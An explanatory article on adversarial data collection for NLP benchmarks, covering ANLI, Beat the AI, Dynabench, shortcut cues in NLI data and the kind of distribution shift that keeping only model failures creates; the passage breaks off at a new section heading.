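# Adversarial data collection as a test of robustness to distribution shift

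## Benchmarks, shortcut cues and distribution shift

Adversarial data collection is a way of building datasets for machine learning. People write examples that are meant to make a particular model (the target model) fail, but that other people still answer correctly. Researchers then retrain the model on these examples, and the writers try to make the stronger version fail. Each cycle is called a round. The method comes from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, used it over three rounds to build a benchmark called ANLI. Researchers who use the method hope to get harder tests and models that cope with text unlike their training data. Whether it achieves either depends on what ordinary tests measure and where they go wrong.

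### Test sets and two tasks

A supervised model learns from a training set, which pairs inputs with their correct answers (labels). Researchers then score it on a held-out test set. A benchmark is a test set that many groups use to compare models. Researchers usually create the training and test sets by randomly splitting one large pool of examples, so the examples in both are independent draws from the same distribution ("i.i.d."). A high score is evidence that the model will do about as well on more examples from the same pool, but it gives little reason to expect the same on text from a different source, writer or year.

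I.i.d. testing also hides failures on data from the training distribution. In *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems*, Ettinger, Rao and colleagues (2017) object that a system gains too little from learning to handle phenomena that are rare in a corpus. They give the example of negation, which is infrequent enough that a model can ignore it in training with almost no loss in performance.

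Two tasks recur in the literature on adversarial collection. One is natural language inference (NLI), in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, which is labeled "neutral". SNLI, an NLI dataset from 2015, uses image captions as premises, such as "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." This caption entails the hypothesis that at least three people are on a loading dock and contradicts the hypothesis that the woman takes no money for her sticks. The hypothesis that she sells them to support her family is neutral, because the caption doesn't settle whether it is true. Models are scored on accuracy, and random guessing gets 33% when the three labels are equally common.

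In span-based question answering, a model receives a passage and a question and must answer with a span, which is a stretch of words from the passage. Ettinger and colleagues give a sentence about a sports club, UCD, which became Dublin champions "by beating St Vincents in the final". The correct answer to "Who beat someone?" is "UCD". The two standard metrics are exact match, which counts an answer only if it is identical to the reference span, and F1, which gives partial credit for shared words. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the model's words that are in the reference and R is the share of the reference's words that the model returned. If the question were "Who did UCD beat?", the reference span would be "St Vincents", and a model that answered "beating St Vincents" would score 0 on exact match. Its F1 would be 0.8, because two of its three words are in the reference (P = 2/3)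 and no reference word is missing (R = 1).

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) show that a model's i.i.d. score can fail to carry over to new questions about similar passages. They trained RoBERTa, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, on 23,100 questions about the opening words of Wikipedia articles. It reached an exact match of 73.5 and an F1 of 80.5 on further questions from the same dataset. Crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) then wrote new questions about passages from the same pool, with no model to fool. On those questions, exact match fell to 32.7 and F1 to 50.1. The main change was who wrote the questions and how, but some of the fall may come from the choice of passages, since this test set kept only those on which a different, adversarial question had fooled another model.

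### Shortcut cues

A model can also do well on a test set without doing the task, by using shortcut cues, which are surface patterns that predict the label in one dataset but aren't part of the task. The best-documented case is in natural language inference (NLI).

For SNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. MultiNLI (MNLI), a later dataset covering several genres of text, used the same procedure. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) tested whether the wording of the hypothesis gives the label away. They trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone. The correct label depends on how the hypothesis relates to the premise, so if the wording gave nothing away, the classifier's accuracy should be near 33%, the level expected from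 guessing among three labels. Nie and colleagues later repeated the test with RoBERTa, a much stronger model.

| Model | What it reads | SNLI | MNLI, same genres as training | MNLI, other genres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common label | nothing | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| fastText | hypothesis | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |
| RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI | hypothesis | 71.8 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| RoBERTa, trained on these plus ANLI and FEVER (a fact-checking set) | hypothesis | 71.4 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
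| The same training data | premise and hypothesis | 92.6 | 91.0 | 90.6 |

So a model that never sees the premise gets about 71% on SNLI and 60% on MNLI, roughly double the chance rate.

The cues come from the habits of people who must write many sentences quickly. To produce an entailed hypothesis, workers generalised, replacing "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some" or "at least". For a neutral one, they added a purpose or a cause. For a contradiction, they used negation or wrote that somebody was sleeping, which rules out nearly any activity in a photograph. Gururangan and colleagues trace some of this to the SNLI instructions, whose sample premise about two dogs in a field came with hypotheses about animals outdoors and puppies trying to catch a stick. Length is also a cue, since half of all SNLI hypotheses with 12 or more words are neutral. Even the most telling words are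 fairly rare, so the problem comes from many small habits combined, and deleting a handful of words would not fix it.

The existence of a cue does not prove that full models rely on it, so Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into an easy part, which the hypothesis-only classifier got right, and a hard part, which it got wrong. DIIN, the best of the three NLI models they retrained, scored 86.5% on SNLI as a whole, 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. On MNLI it scored 77.0%, 87.6% and 64.1%. The gap probably overstates the model's reliance on cues, since some hard examples may be harder for other reasons, but cues clearly contribute a good deal to the overall score. The model had also learned something about inference, since 72.7% is far above chance.

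Filtering out the easy examples after collection is a poor remedy for shortcut cues. If one removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word remains in entailed and neutral hypotheses and becomes a cue for those labels instead. The fault lies in the mix of examples rather than in any single one, which is one reason to look for a different way to collect data.

*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on NLI data that language models wrote, and that they transfer better between these machine-written datasets than from them to SNLI. For SNLI, *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top features a hypothesis-only model uses to identify contradictions.

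### Types of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a model was trained on and the one it is tested on. Write x for the input, y for the label, p for the training distribution and q for the test distribution. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(x) is the distribution of inputs, and p(y | x) describes how labels depend on inputs, which defines the task. Each standard type of shift changes one factor while holding another fixed.

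Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while the labelling stays the same, so q(x, y) = q(x) p(y | x). The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier trained to distinguish cats from dogs in photographs and then tested only on cartoons.

Under label shift, the frequency of the labels changes but the distribution of inputs for each label does not, so q(x, y) = q(y) p(x | y). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the hypothetical example of a pneumonia detector trained on patients of whom 0.1% have the disease. Months later, in January, the unchanged model flags 5% of patients. The true share may be even higher, since a model trained when the disease was rare should underestimate its prevalence.

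Under concept shift, the distribution of inputs stays the same but the labelling changes, so q(x, y) = p(x) q(y | x). *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) gives the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review but praise in a mascara review. The survey calls this "label shift", a term most other authors reserve for a change in p(y).

Label shift also changes p(y | x), through Bayes' rule. Suppose 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a coughing patient has pneumonia with a probability of about 0.9%; at 5%, the probability is about 32%. The rate of coughing in each group is the same in both cases, but the best prediction from a cough is different. In practice, shifts often mix the types. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) calls covariate and label shift the most popular assumptions, and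 notes the criticism that neither alone is sufficient for common problems.

This notation also explains why shortcut cues fail. In NLI the input is a pair, premise s and hypothesis h. A model that reads only h can at best learn

p(y | h) = Σ_s p(y | s, h) p(s | h)

where the sum runs over premises. Let the shift be purely covariate, so that p(y | s, h) stays put and every pair keeps its right label. The second factor, p(s | h), can still change, because new writers may pair negated hypotheses with premises that entail them. The cue then points the wrong way although the task is the same. A model that had learned p(y | s, h) correctly for every pair would lose nothing.

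No model can withstand every shift. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, a 2021 work on distributional shift, demonstrates this with a two-label task in which the inputs stay the same but the labels are swapped, so that q(y | x) = 1 − p(y | x). A model's accuracies under p and q always add up to 100%, so improving one lowers the other. Models can also fail in less contrived cases. Lipton and colleagues note that the test distribution may contain inputs that the training distribution never produces, and the training data do not determine the right answers for those inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) starts from the observation that success depends on how similar the two distributions are, and studies which assumptions about them make learning possible.

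Any claim that a model is "robust" depends on an assumption about which shifts count. Kaushik and colleagues remark that few NLP papers state this assumption. The usual tacit one is that each input has one right answer and that only the input distribution, p(x), changes. This is a reasonable approximation for NLI and factual questions, though people disagree about some labels.

### Two motives, and the first builders and breakers

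Nie and colleagues give two reasons for bringing an adversary into data collection. The first is that benchmarks become too easy for models. By their account, models took around 15 years to come near human performance on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 7 to pass it on ImageNet, a set of photographs. GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018, needed a harder successor the next year. The second reason is that shortcut cues inflate scores, as described above. If a model relies on such cues, a person who looks for its weaknesses should find them easily.

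Researchers were paying or inviting people to break models before ANLI. In 2017, Ettinger and colleagues ran *Build It Break It, The Language Edition*, which they adapted from a computer-security contest. Builders made systems, mainly to tell positive from negative film reviews. Breakers studied the systems' output on sample data and then wrote minimal pairs, each made up of an original sentence and a slightly altered one. The organisers give the example of "I love this movie!" and "I'm mad for this movie!", since a crude system might treat "mad" as negative. A pair broke a system if the system got one sentence right and the other wrong, which showed more exactly where the system began to fail than a single error would. Each of the six sentiment systems broke on 24% to 29% of the pairs.

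The contest stopped after one pass, with no retraining. The breakers supplied the labels for their own examples. The organisers found some of those labels questionable and recommended that outsiders check them next time, since a system can be marked wrong for a correct answer if the example is mislabelled.

In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) repeatedly retrained a detector of offensive messages on examples it had missed. The starting model had an F1 of 83.3 on its own test set (here F1 combines precision and recall for the offensive class). Crowd workers typed messages they considered offensive and saw at once whether the model missed them. The researchers retrained the model after every 1,000 missed messages, and from the second round on, a message counted only if both the original model and the latest one missed it. Workers could earn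 five points per session, with two tries for each. Their average score fell from 4.56 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third.

People wrote differently when they were trying to fool a model. Profanity appeared in 2.6% of the offensive messages from the first adversarial round, compared with 18.2% of those from a control group that had no model to beat. The adversarial messages also used the word "not" and figurative language more often. On the test messages from all three rounds together, the final model reached an F1 of 67.6, against 41.8 for a model trained on equally many control messages. Part of that advantage arose because the final model had trained on messages from the same rounds, so its training and test data came from the same distribution. On the original test set, however, the final model scored 78.0, about five points below the model it replaced.

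A fourth round is more instructive about distribution shift because it changed the format of the attacks. Dinan and colleagues let workers attack the final model with replies inside a conversation, where a harmless sentence can become an insult. Their average score rose from 1.6 to 2.89. Three rounds had made the model more robust to attacks in single messages, but the change of format undid much of that improvement. Nie and colleagues applied the same iterative process to natural language inference (NLI) on a far larger scale, and had other people confirm the label whenever a writer fooled the model.

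## How a round of adversarial collection works

Each of ANLI's three rounds went through the same steps: writing, verification, a split of the data and retraining.

### From a passage to a verified example

The writers worked on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each writer received a target label and a context, which is the premise in NLI. The context was a passage of several sentences, much longer than the image captions in SNLI. The writer had to come up with a hypothesis for which the target label was correct but which the target model would label differently. Nie and colleagues' instructions avoided the terms of logic and described an entailed hypothesis as "definitely correct" given the context, a contradiction as "definitely incorrect" and a neutral hypothesis as neither.

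The target model labelled each hypothesis immediately, and the writer saw the probability it gave to each of the three labels, so the writer could tell how close the attempt had come to fooling the model. If the model chose the target label, the writer tried again with the same context, up to 5 times in round 1 and up to 10 times in rounds 2 and 3. If the model chose a different label, the writer stopped and explained why the model might have been wrong.

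In one published example from round 2, the context defines a melee weapon as any weapon for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was contradiction, and the writer's hypothesis was "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The target model labelled it an entailment, perhaps because all its main words occur in the context. The writer explained that these weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat but not for ranged combat.

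The mistake might be the writer's, so two other workers, called verifiers, labelled the same pair. If both chose the writer's label, the example counted as a verified model error. If they disagreed, a third verifier broke the tie. For the melee example, the first verifier chose contradiction, the second chose neutral and the third chose contradiction, so the example was kept and went into the development set. The second verifier probably chose neutral because the passage contrasts melee weapons with ranged ones but contains no explicit statement that a melee weapon is ineffective at a distance.

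If two verifiers agreed on a different label from the writer's, the pair took that label and went into the training set. If the verifiers could not agree, Nie and colleagues discarded the pair. Writers earned a bonus for each hypothesis that fooled the model and passed verification, so mislabeled examples earned no bonus. Base pay also rose as the rounds became harder.

The labels from this process look about as reliable as those of ordinary NLI datasets. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when everyone agrees, was 0.72, 0.69 and 0.68 in the three rounds, compared with 0.70 for SNLI. The ANLI figures somewhat overstate agreement, because they cover the development and test sets, whose examples had already passed verification. Better evidence comes from a linguist who reviewed 500 development examples per round and flagged only 3% to 4% as ambiguous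 or debatable.

### Different rules for training and test data

The test set and the development set, which researchers use to tune a model, contained only verified model errors. The training set contained the remaining verified errors, the pairs whose label the verifiers had changed, and every hypothesis that the target model had labelled as the writer intended. Nobody verified this last group.

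ANLI has 162,865 training examples, 3,200 development examples and 3,200 test examples. Its verified model error rate was 9.52% over the three rounds. This rate is

verified model error rate = (model errors whose label other people confirmed) / (all examples written)

By a rough calculation, the writers produced about 16,000 verified errors, of which 6,400 went into the development and test sets. The remaining 10,000 or so make up about 6% of the training set. ANLI's training set therefore consists mostly of failed attacks, although its test set contains only successful ones.

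Verification also roughly halved the error rate that Nie and colleagues measured. The target models disagreed with the writer on 18.54% of all examples, but only about half of these disagreements were confirmed as model errors.

The test set also had to have balanced labels and include some examples from writers who contributed nothing to the training set. Nie and colleagues added these test-only writers because models can learn the habits of individual annotators. If a model did much worse on examples from unfamiliar writers, that would be evidence that it had done so.

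After splitting the data, the researchers trained the next round's target model on the current round's training set and all the earlier data.

### The three rounds

The target model was BERT in round 1 and its successor, RoBERTa, from round 2 on. RoBERTa has the same basic design as BERT but was trained on more data with a better procedure.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | BERT | several RoBERTa models | several RoBERTa models |
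| Its training data | SNLI, MNLI | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 |
| Source of contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia (new passages) | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides, an older NLI dataset |
| Training examples | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Test examples | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,200 |
| Error rate before verification | 29.68% | 16.59% | 17.47% |
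| Verified model error rate | 18.33% | 8.07% | 8.60% |
| Mean tries | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Mean time per verified error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

The RoBERTa models within a round differed only in their random training seed. The system picked one at random for each turn, so a writer who found a quirk in one model could not exploit it repeatedly.

The verified model error rate fell by more than half between rounds 1 and 2. The target model changed from BERT to RoBERTa between those rounds, and RoBERTa was already much better at NLI, so the drop may not be due to the adversarial training data. The rise in mean tries also overstates the change, because writers were allowed 10 attempts instead of 5 and some continued when they would previously have had to give up. Nie and colleagues treat the error rate as a measure of model quality only if the writers' skill and the difficulty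 of the contexts stay constant.

Between rounds 2 and 3 the type of model stayed the same, but the contexts changed. The overall rate rose slightly, from 8.07% to 8.60%. On Wikipedia contexts alone it fell to 6.92%, and writers needed 7.4 tries on average. The new target model was therefore somewhat harder to fool on the kind of text used in earlier rounds, but the unfamiliar genres more than offset this gain.

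### The results in 2019

The next table gives the accuracy, in percent, of several models on each round's test set. The models date from 2019, so the results don't measure how current models perform. XLNet, another pretrained language model from the same period, was never a target.

| Model | Training data | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (target in round 1) | SNLI, MNLI | 0.0 | 28.9 | 28.8 |
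| RoBERTa | SNLI, MNLI | 47.6 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| RoBERTa (target in round 2) | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, round 1 | 68.7 | 19.3 | 22.0 |
| RoBERTa (target in round 3) | SNLI, MNLI, FEVER, rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2 | 44.3 | 20.4 |
| RoBERTa | all of these and round 3 | 73.8 | 48.9 | 44.4 |
| BERT | all of these and round 3 | 57.4 | 48.3 | 43.5 |
| XLNet | all of these and round 3 | 67.6 | 50.7 | 48.3 |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | all of these and round 3 | 49.7 | 46.3 | 42.8 |

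The target models scored 0%, 19.3% and 20.4% on their own rounds. These scores are low because each test set consists of errors that the target made. The scores in rounds 2 and 3 are above zero because the target was a set of RoBERTa models, and a hypothesis only had to fool whichever one was answering. The others may have classified it correctly.

On the first round, RoBERTa scored 47.6% and BERT scored 0%, though both had the same training data. The better pretrained model thus correctly answered almost half of the examples verified as BERT errors, without having trained on any adversarial examples. The second and third rounds were much harder for all four RoBERTa models that read the context. Even after training on all three rounds, RoBERTa scored below 50% on both the second and the third.

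The people who wrote ANLI's hypotheses evidently had habits that a model can exploit without seeing the premise. A hypothesis-only model trained on SNLI and MNLI scored between 29.4% and 33.1% on the three rounds, no better than guessing, so the shortcut cues from those datasets don't carry over. But a hypothesis-only model that also trained on ANLI reached 49.7%, 46.3% and 42.8%. Nie and colleagues call this slightly above chance, which understates a margin of 9 to 16 points. They concede that contradictions may, for instance, contain more negation.

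In rounds 2 and 3, the full RoBERTa model beat its hypothesis-only version by less than 3 points, so access to the context hardly helped it. Either the test examples were too difficult or the training data were bad. To find out which, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone and tested it on MNLI. It scored about 86%, matching BERT trained on SNLI and MNLI, a combined set nearly six times as large. They conclude that the training data are sound and that the test sets were too difficult for the models of the time. That seems right, although RoBERTa is a stronger model than BERT, so the comparison favours ANLI.

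Models trained on ANLI scored slightly lower on test examples by writers whose work was not in the training data. RoBERTa, trained on everything, scored 53.7% on the whole ANLI test set and 49.7% on those writers' examples. XLNet scored 55.1% and 52.0%, and BERT 49.3% and 44.2%. Nie and colleagues call these differences negligible, but they are probably real, because models without any ANLI training show no such gap (RoBERTa scored 31.1% and 31.4%). The test-only writers' examples were apparently no harder in themselves, and the trained models likely gained the 3 to 5 points by learning the other writers' habits.

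### Three target models for question answering

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) applied the method to span-based question answering. Instead of successive rounds, they ran three separate collections, each with a different target model: BiDAF (an older type of network without large-scale pretraining), BERT and RoBERTa. All three models had trained on SQuAD, a large set of crowd-written questions about Wikipedia passages, and the researchers did not retrain them between collections. The instructions and training data stayed fixed, whereas ANLI changed the target model, its training data and sometimes the source of the text from round to round. Differences between the three datasets therefore mostly reflect the strength of the target model.

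A writer read a passage, typed a question and highlighted the correct answer. The target model then answered the same question. If the F1 between the two answers was above 40%, the model's answer counted as correct and the writer had to try again. The threshold had to be this low because an answer can differ by a word or two and still be right. For example, "New York City" should count if the writer highlighted "New York". NLI doesn't need a threshold because two labels are either the same or different.

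Both the training and test sets included only questions that the model answered wrongly. Bartolo and colleagues collected 12,000 questions per target model, 10,000 of them for training. They then gave each development and test question to three other people, and it passed if at least one of them gave the writer's answer. This check is weaker than ANLI's, which required two verifiers to agree with the writer. But people can get a difficult question wrong by overlooking something, so a stricter rule would have removed the hardest valid questions. The share that passed fell from 88% for BiDAF to 85% for BERT and 83% for RoBERTa.

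Writers fooled BiDAF 59.4% of the time, BERT 47.1% and RoBERTa 44.0%. The higher a model scored on SQuAD, the less often writers fooled it, but they fooled RoBERTa nearly as often as BERT even though RoBERTa made about a third fewer mistakes on SQuAD (F1 of 93.6, against 90.3 for BERT). Questions written against stronger models were also harder for people. When Bartolo and colleagues scored a randomly chosen validator's answers against the writer's, the F1 was 78.5 on questions written against BiDAF and 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa.

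Bartolo and colleagues also checked how much the questions depended on the particular copy of the model used to collect them. By design, each target model had an exact match score of 0 on the questions collected against it. They then retrained each model on the same data, with a different random starting point and a different order of examples. The retrained BiDAF answered 11.6% of the test questions correctly, BERT 18.9% and RoBERTa 16.1%. The original copies had failed on these questions because of chance differences in training, not a general weakness of the model. Bartolo and colleagues suggest using several target models at once, as Nie's team had done from the second round of ANLI onward.

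### Trained annotators for hate speech

The most thorough redesign was *Learning from the Worst* (Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues, 2020), which collected four rounds of about 10,000 entries each for hate speech detection. The first target was a RoBERTa model trained on 468,928 entries from 11 existing datasets. The researchers hired and trained 20 annotators instead of using an anonymous crowd, partly because the subject is difficult and partly to look after people who would be writing hateful text for months.

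Vidgen and colleagues also changed the instructions from round to round. In round 1, annotators wrote whatever they thought would fool the model. In round 2, they worked from a list of known weaknesses. Some wrote unrealistic entries to fit the list, so in rounds 3 and 4 annotators took inspiration from real hateful content online and altered it substantially. Other annotators had relied on templates, changing only the name of the group from one entry to the next. Templates raised an annotator's success rate but were easy for the next model to learn, and the researchers banned them.

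From the second round on, half the entries were label-flipping edits. An annotator took an existing entry and changed as little as possible to make hateful text harmless, or the reverse. One way was to replace "black people" with "the local council" as the target of a complaint. Annotators made these edits without seeing the model's response. The two versions share most of their words, so a model that relies on individual words will tend to get one of them wrong.

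The test sets also differ from ANLI's in that they include failed attacks and edits. Vidgen and colleagues put 80% of each round's entries into the training set, 10% into the development set and 10% into the test set, whether or not an entry had fooled the model.

About half of the test entries came from annotators who wrote nothing for the training set. This separation mattered more than it had in ANLI. After the second round, the model did well on a test set with the same annotators as the training set, but its performance dropped substantially when the researchers held some annotators out. This is plausibly because the pool was small, and a few people who each write many hundreds of entries strongly influence the data.

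### Dynabench

Each of these projects had to build its own system for showing a model's answers to writers. In September 2020, Facebook AI (now Meta AI) launched Dynabench, a public website that did this for several tasks. *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) describes the first four: NLI, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech. ANLI supplied the first three rounds of the NLI task, the *Beat the AI* questions supplied the first round of question answering, and the hate speech collection ran on the platform. Writers on Dynabench could see the model's probabilities and the words that had most influenced its answer.

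Researchers designed later rounds to correct faults in earlier ones. For a fourth round of NLI, the target combined two models with different architectures, so that the examples would depend less on the weaknesses of RoBERTa. In sentiment analysis, some writers wrote sentences from scratch, while others edited a sentence from a real product or service review until it fooled the model. The edited sentences had more varied language.

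Adversarial examples cost more than ordinary ones, because many attempts fail and the successes need checking. Kiela and colleagues put the average at about $1.00 for an ANLI example, compared with $0.50 for a validated SNLI example and $0.64 for one from MNLI. They expect costs to rise with each round as models get harder to fool, but hope the resulting benchmarks will last longer and so justify the expense.

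At first, adding a task to the platform took months of programming. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to writing a short configuration file that lists the inputs, the outputs and the rule for deciding whether the model was right. The software then builds the pages for writers and verifiers and computes the verified model error rate. The task's owner still makes choices that affect this rate, such as how many verifiers must agree. By 2022 the platform had hosted 24 tasks, 38 rounds and 559,229 examples. MLCommons, which runs the MLPerf hardware benchmarks, later set up a working group to develop the platform. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of evaluation methods, still lists adversarial data collection as a way to design benchmarks and cites ANLI and Dynabench.

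### Fooling a live model and scoring on a frozen test set

Meta AI created Dynabench to evaluate models as well as to collect hard examples. Its post *Introducing Dynabench* (2020) argues that researchers should measure how often people can fool a model, rather than judging it mainly by accuracy on a fixed dataset. The post compares this to an oral exam, in which a student who has only memorised facts can't get through the follow-up questions. It also claims that the process "cannot saturate", meaning that models can't exhaust it, because a new round can always start with a better target model. This applies only to the live process, since the test set from any single round is fixed, like SNLI.

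An adversarial collection therefore yields two error rates, which can differ widely. In the second round of ANLI, 8.07% of the hypotheses led to verified errors by the target model, while the same model got 80.7% of that round's test set wrong. The first figure, the live rate, counts every attempt, but the test set contains only the attempts that worked, so the test score doesn't measure how often people could fool the model.

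The hate speech test set includes failed attacks as well as successful ones. The scores below are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless entries.

| Round | Share of entries that fooled the round's target | That target's score on the round's test set | Round 4 target's score on the same test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% | 44.8 | 92.0 |
| 2 | 34.3% | 66.1 | 78.0 |
| 3 | 27.8% | 77.0 | 75.9 |
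| 4 | 27.7% | 76.0 | 76.0 |

In every row, the live error rate and the target's own score add up to roughly 100, as expected if the test set is a fair sample of everything the annotators wrote. This relation does not hold in ANLI.

Even so, the two measurements can conflict about progress. Annotators fooled the second target model much less often than the first (34.3% against 54.7%), but the second model did no better on the frozen test sets from rounds 3 and 4. It scored 62.9 and 60.9, while the first scored 66.1 and 60.9. The live rate may have fallen for other reasons. Half of the entries in round 2 were edits made without feedback from the model, and the published rate appears to include them. Vidgen and colleagues also point out that annotators became more skilled with practice, so a constant error rate in later rounds can hide an improvement in the model. A frozen test set avoids both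 problems because every model is tested on the same entries.

Live rates also depend on the rule for deciding who won. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) describe writing 100 questions against a fixed question-answering model on Dynabench. All three had postgraduate training in linguistics and language processing. By their count they fooled the model 55 times, but the platform credited them with only 45 of these successes. It used the 40% threshold from *Beat the AI*, which counted some plainly wrong answers as wins for the model. Asked what a film producer was working on, the model answered "Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy", when the correct answer was a sequel to that film. Counting every word, the two answers have an F1 of about 0.73, which is above the threshold. When one of the writers worked alone, each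 credited success took about 26 minutes, far longer than the 3 to 6 minutes per verified error in ANLI.

Published rates sometimes conflict even for the same data. Kiela and colleagues define their "validated model error rate" in the same way as ANLI's verified rate. They report 33.24% for 170,294 NLI examples, but nearly all of these come from ANLI, where the rate was 9.52%. For the 41,255 hate speech entries they report 43.90%, whereas Vidgen and colleagues give an overall error rate of 36.6%. The counting must have differed in some way, and neither pair of figures is safe to compare without knowing how. The choice of unit can matter just as much. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), people tried to make a language model break the priority between conflicting instructions. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks but with only 1.5% of their attempts.

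Kiela and colleagues recommend measuring the live error rate and also testing each new model on good ordinary test sets and the frozen sets from all earlier rounds, perhaps with more weight on recent rounds. If writers concentrate on the latest weakness, models trained on their examples could get worse on the kinds of examples collected earlier, and the live error rate alone would not reveal the decline.

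## What kind of distribution shift the rounds create

An ANLI test set differs from SNLI and MNLI in its source texts and its writers, as any new dataset would. It also contains only examples that one of its target models got wrong. Natural shifts involve no such selection, and we can work out its effect on test scores with elementary probability.

### Keeping only the failures

Suppose that writers draw inputs from a distribution p(x), that each input has one right answer y, and that the test set keeps exactly those inputs on which the target model f is wrong. The test distribution is then

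q(x) = p(x | f(x) ≠ y) = p(x) · I(f(x) ≠ y) / e

where I(...) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and e is the share of all inputs that f gets wrong. Inputs that f gets right disappear, and the rest become 1/e times as common. In round 2 of ANLI, where the verified model error rate was 8.07%, failures are about 12 times as common in the test set as they were among the hypotheses people wrote.

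When each input has only one right answer, this is covariate shift. Reweighting the test examples, a common correction for covariate shift, can't recover a model's accuracy on p here, because the test set contains none of the inputs that f gets right.

People don't always agree on the answer, though. Let p(y | x) be the share of people who would give input x the label y. An example enters the test set only if its label differs from f's answer, so

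q(y | x) = p(y | x) / (1 − p(f(x) | x)) for every label y other than f(x)

and q(y | x) is 0 for f's own answer. The labelling has now changed too, and always against f. Suppose 60% of people think a premise entails a hypothesis, 40% think the pair is neutral, and f answers "entailment". A writer whose target label was entailment has failed to fool the model. A writer whose target label was neutral has succeeded. The pair can therefore enter the test set only as neutral, and f loses the point for giving the majority's answer, as does any other model that sides with the majority.

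Verification catches some of these cases. If verifiers split 60 to 40 like everyone else, there is about a 35% chance that at least two out of three will confirm the neutral label. Otherwise, the pair stays out of the test set. Nobody knows how many such pairs ANLI contains, because finding out would take labels from many people for each pair. *A Rose by Any Other Name* (2024), which studies how people's labels spread over the possible answers in NLI, treats that information as inaccessible for ANLI. The effect is probably modest, because a linguist found only 3% to 4% of the development examples ambiguous or debatable.

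### How a second model scores on the target's failures

Let g be some other model. Its accuracy on the test set is the probability that it is right given that f is wrong:

accuracy of g = P(g right | f wrong) = 1 − P(g wrong | f wrong)

The last term is the error overlap, the share of f's errors that g also makes. Suppose f and g each get 90% of 1,000 items right, and the 100 items that f gets wrong become the test set. If the two models' errors are independent, g gets about 10 of these wrong and scores about 90%, the same as on the full 1,000. If g shares 60 of f's errors, it scores 40%. f itself scores 0%.

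If g is more accurate than f, its score on f's failures can't fall below a certain level. For example, if g is right on 95% of the 1,000 items, it makes 50 errors, so it must get at least half of f's 100 failures right. In general, g's score on those failures is at least 1 − e(g)/e(f), where e(g) and e(f) are the two models' error rates on everything people wrote.

The test set also carries little information about g's overall accuracy, which is

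(1 − e) · P(g right | f right) + e · P(g right | f wrong)

Only the second term depends on the test set. In round 2, e was 8%, so a 10-point gain on the frozen test set adds only 0.8 points to accuracy on everything the writers produced. A one-point loss on the discarded examples would cancel that gain.

Nor does a large error overlap prove that two models work alike. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 items are so easy that every model gets them right, and that each model has an even chance on the other 200, independently of all other models. Each model is again 90% accurate overall. But all of f's failures are now among the hard items, so g scores about 50% on them. If d(x) is the chance that a typical model fails on x, and models fail independently once x is fixed, the overlap is

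E[d²] / E[d] = E[d] + Var(d) / E[d]

The more the items vary in difficulty, the more errors unrelated models will share.

ANLI shows signs of both causes. RoBERTa, trained on SNLI and MNLI, scored 47.6% on BERT's failures from round 1, so it got 52.4% of them wrong. If the two models' errors were independent, RoBERTa should have scored about as well on these failures as on all the hypotheses from that round. Nobody has published its accuracy on all of them, but BERT was shown to be wrong on only 18.33%, and RoBERTa is the better model. The two must therefore have shared many errors, if only because some hypotheses were hard for any model of the time.

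A model's resemblance to the target probably matters in the later rounds, when the target was RoBERTa. Trained on the same data, RoBERTa beat BERT by about 4 points on MNLI but scored lower than BERT, and well below chance, on the test sets of rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues conclude that their writers had found weaknesses of RoBERTa models in general, and that BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet have different weaknesses.

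### New questions, attempts to fool and successful attempts

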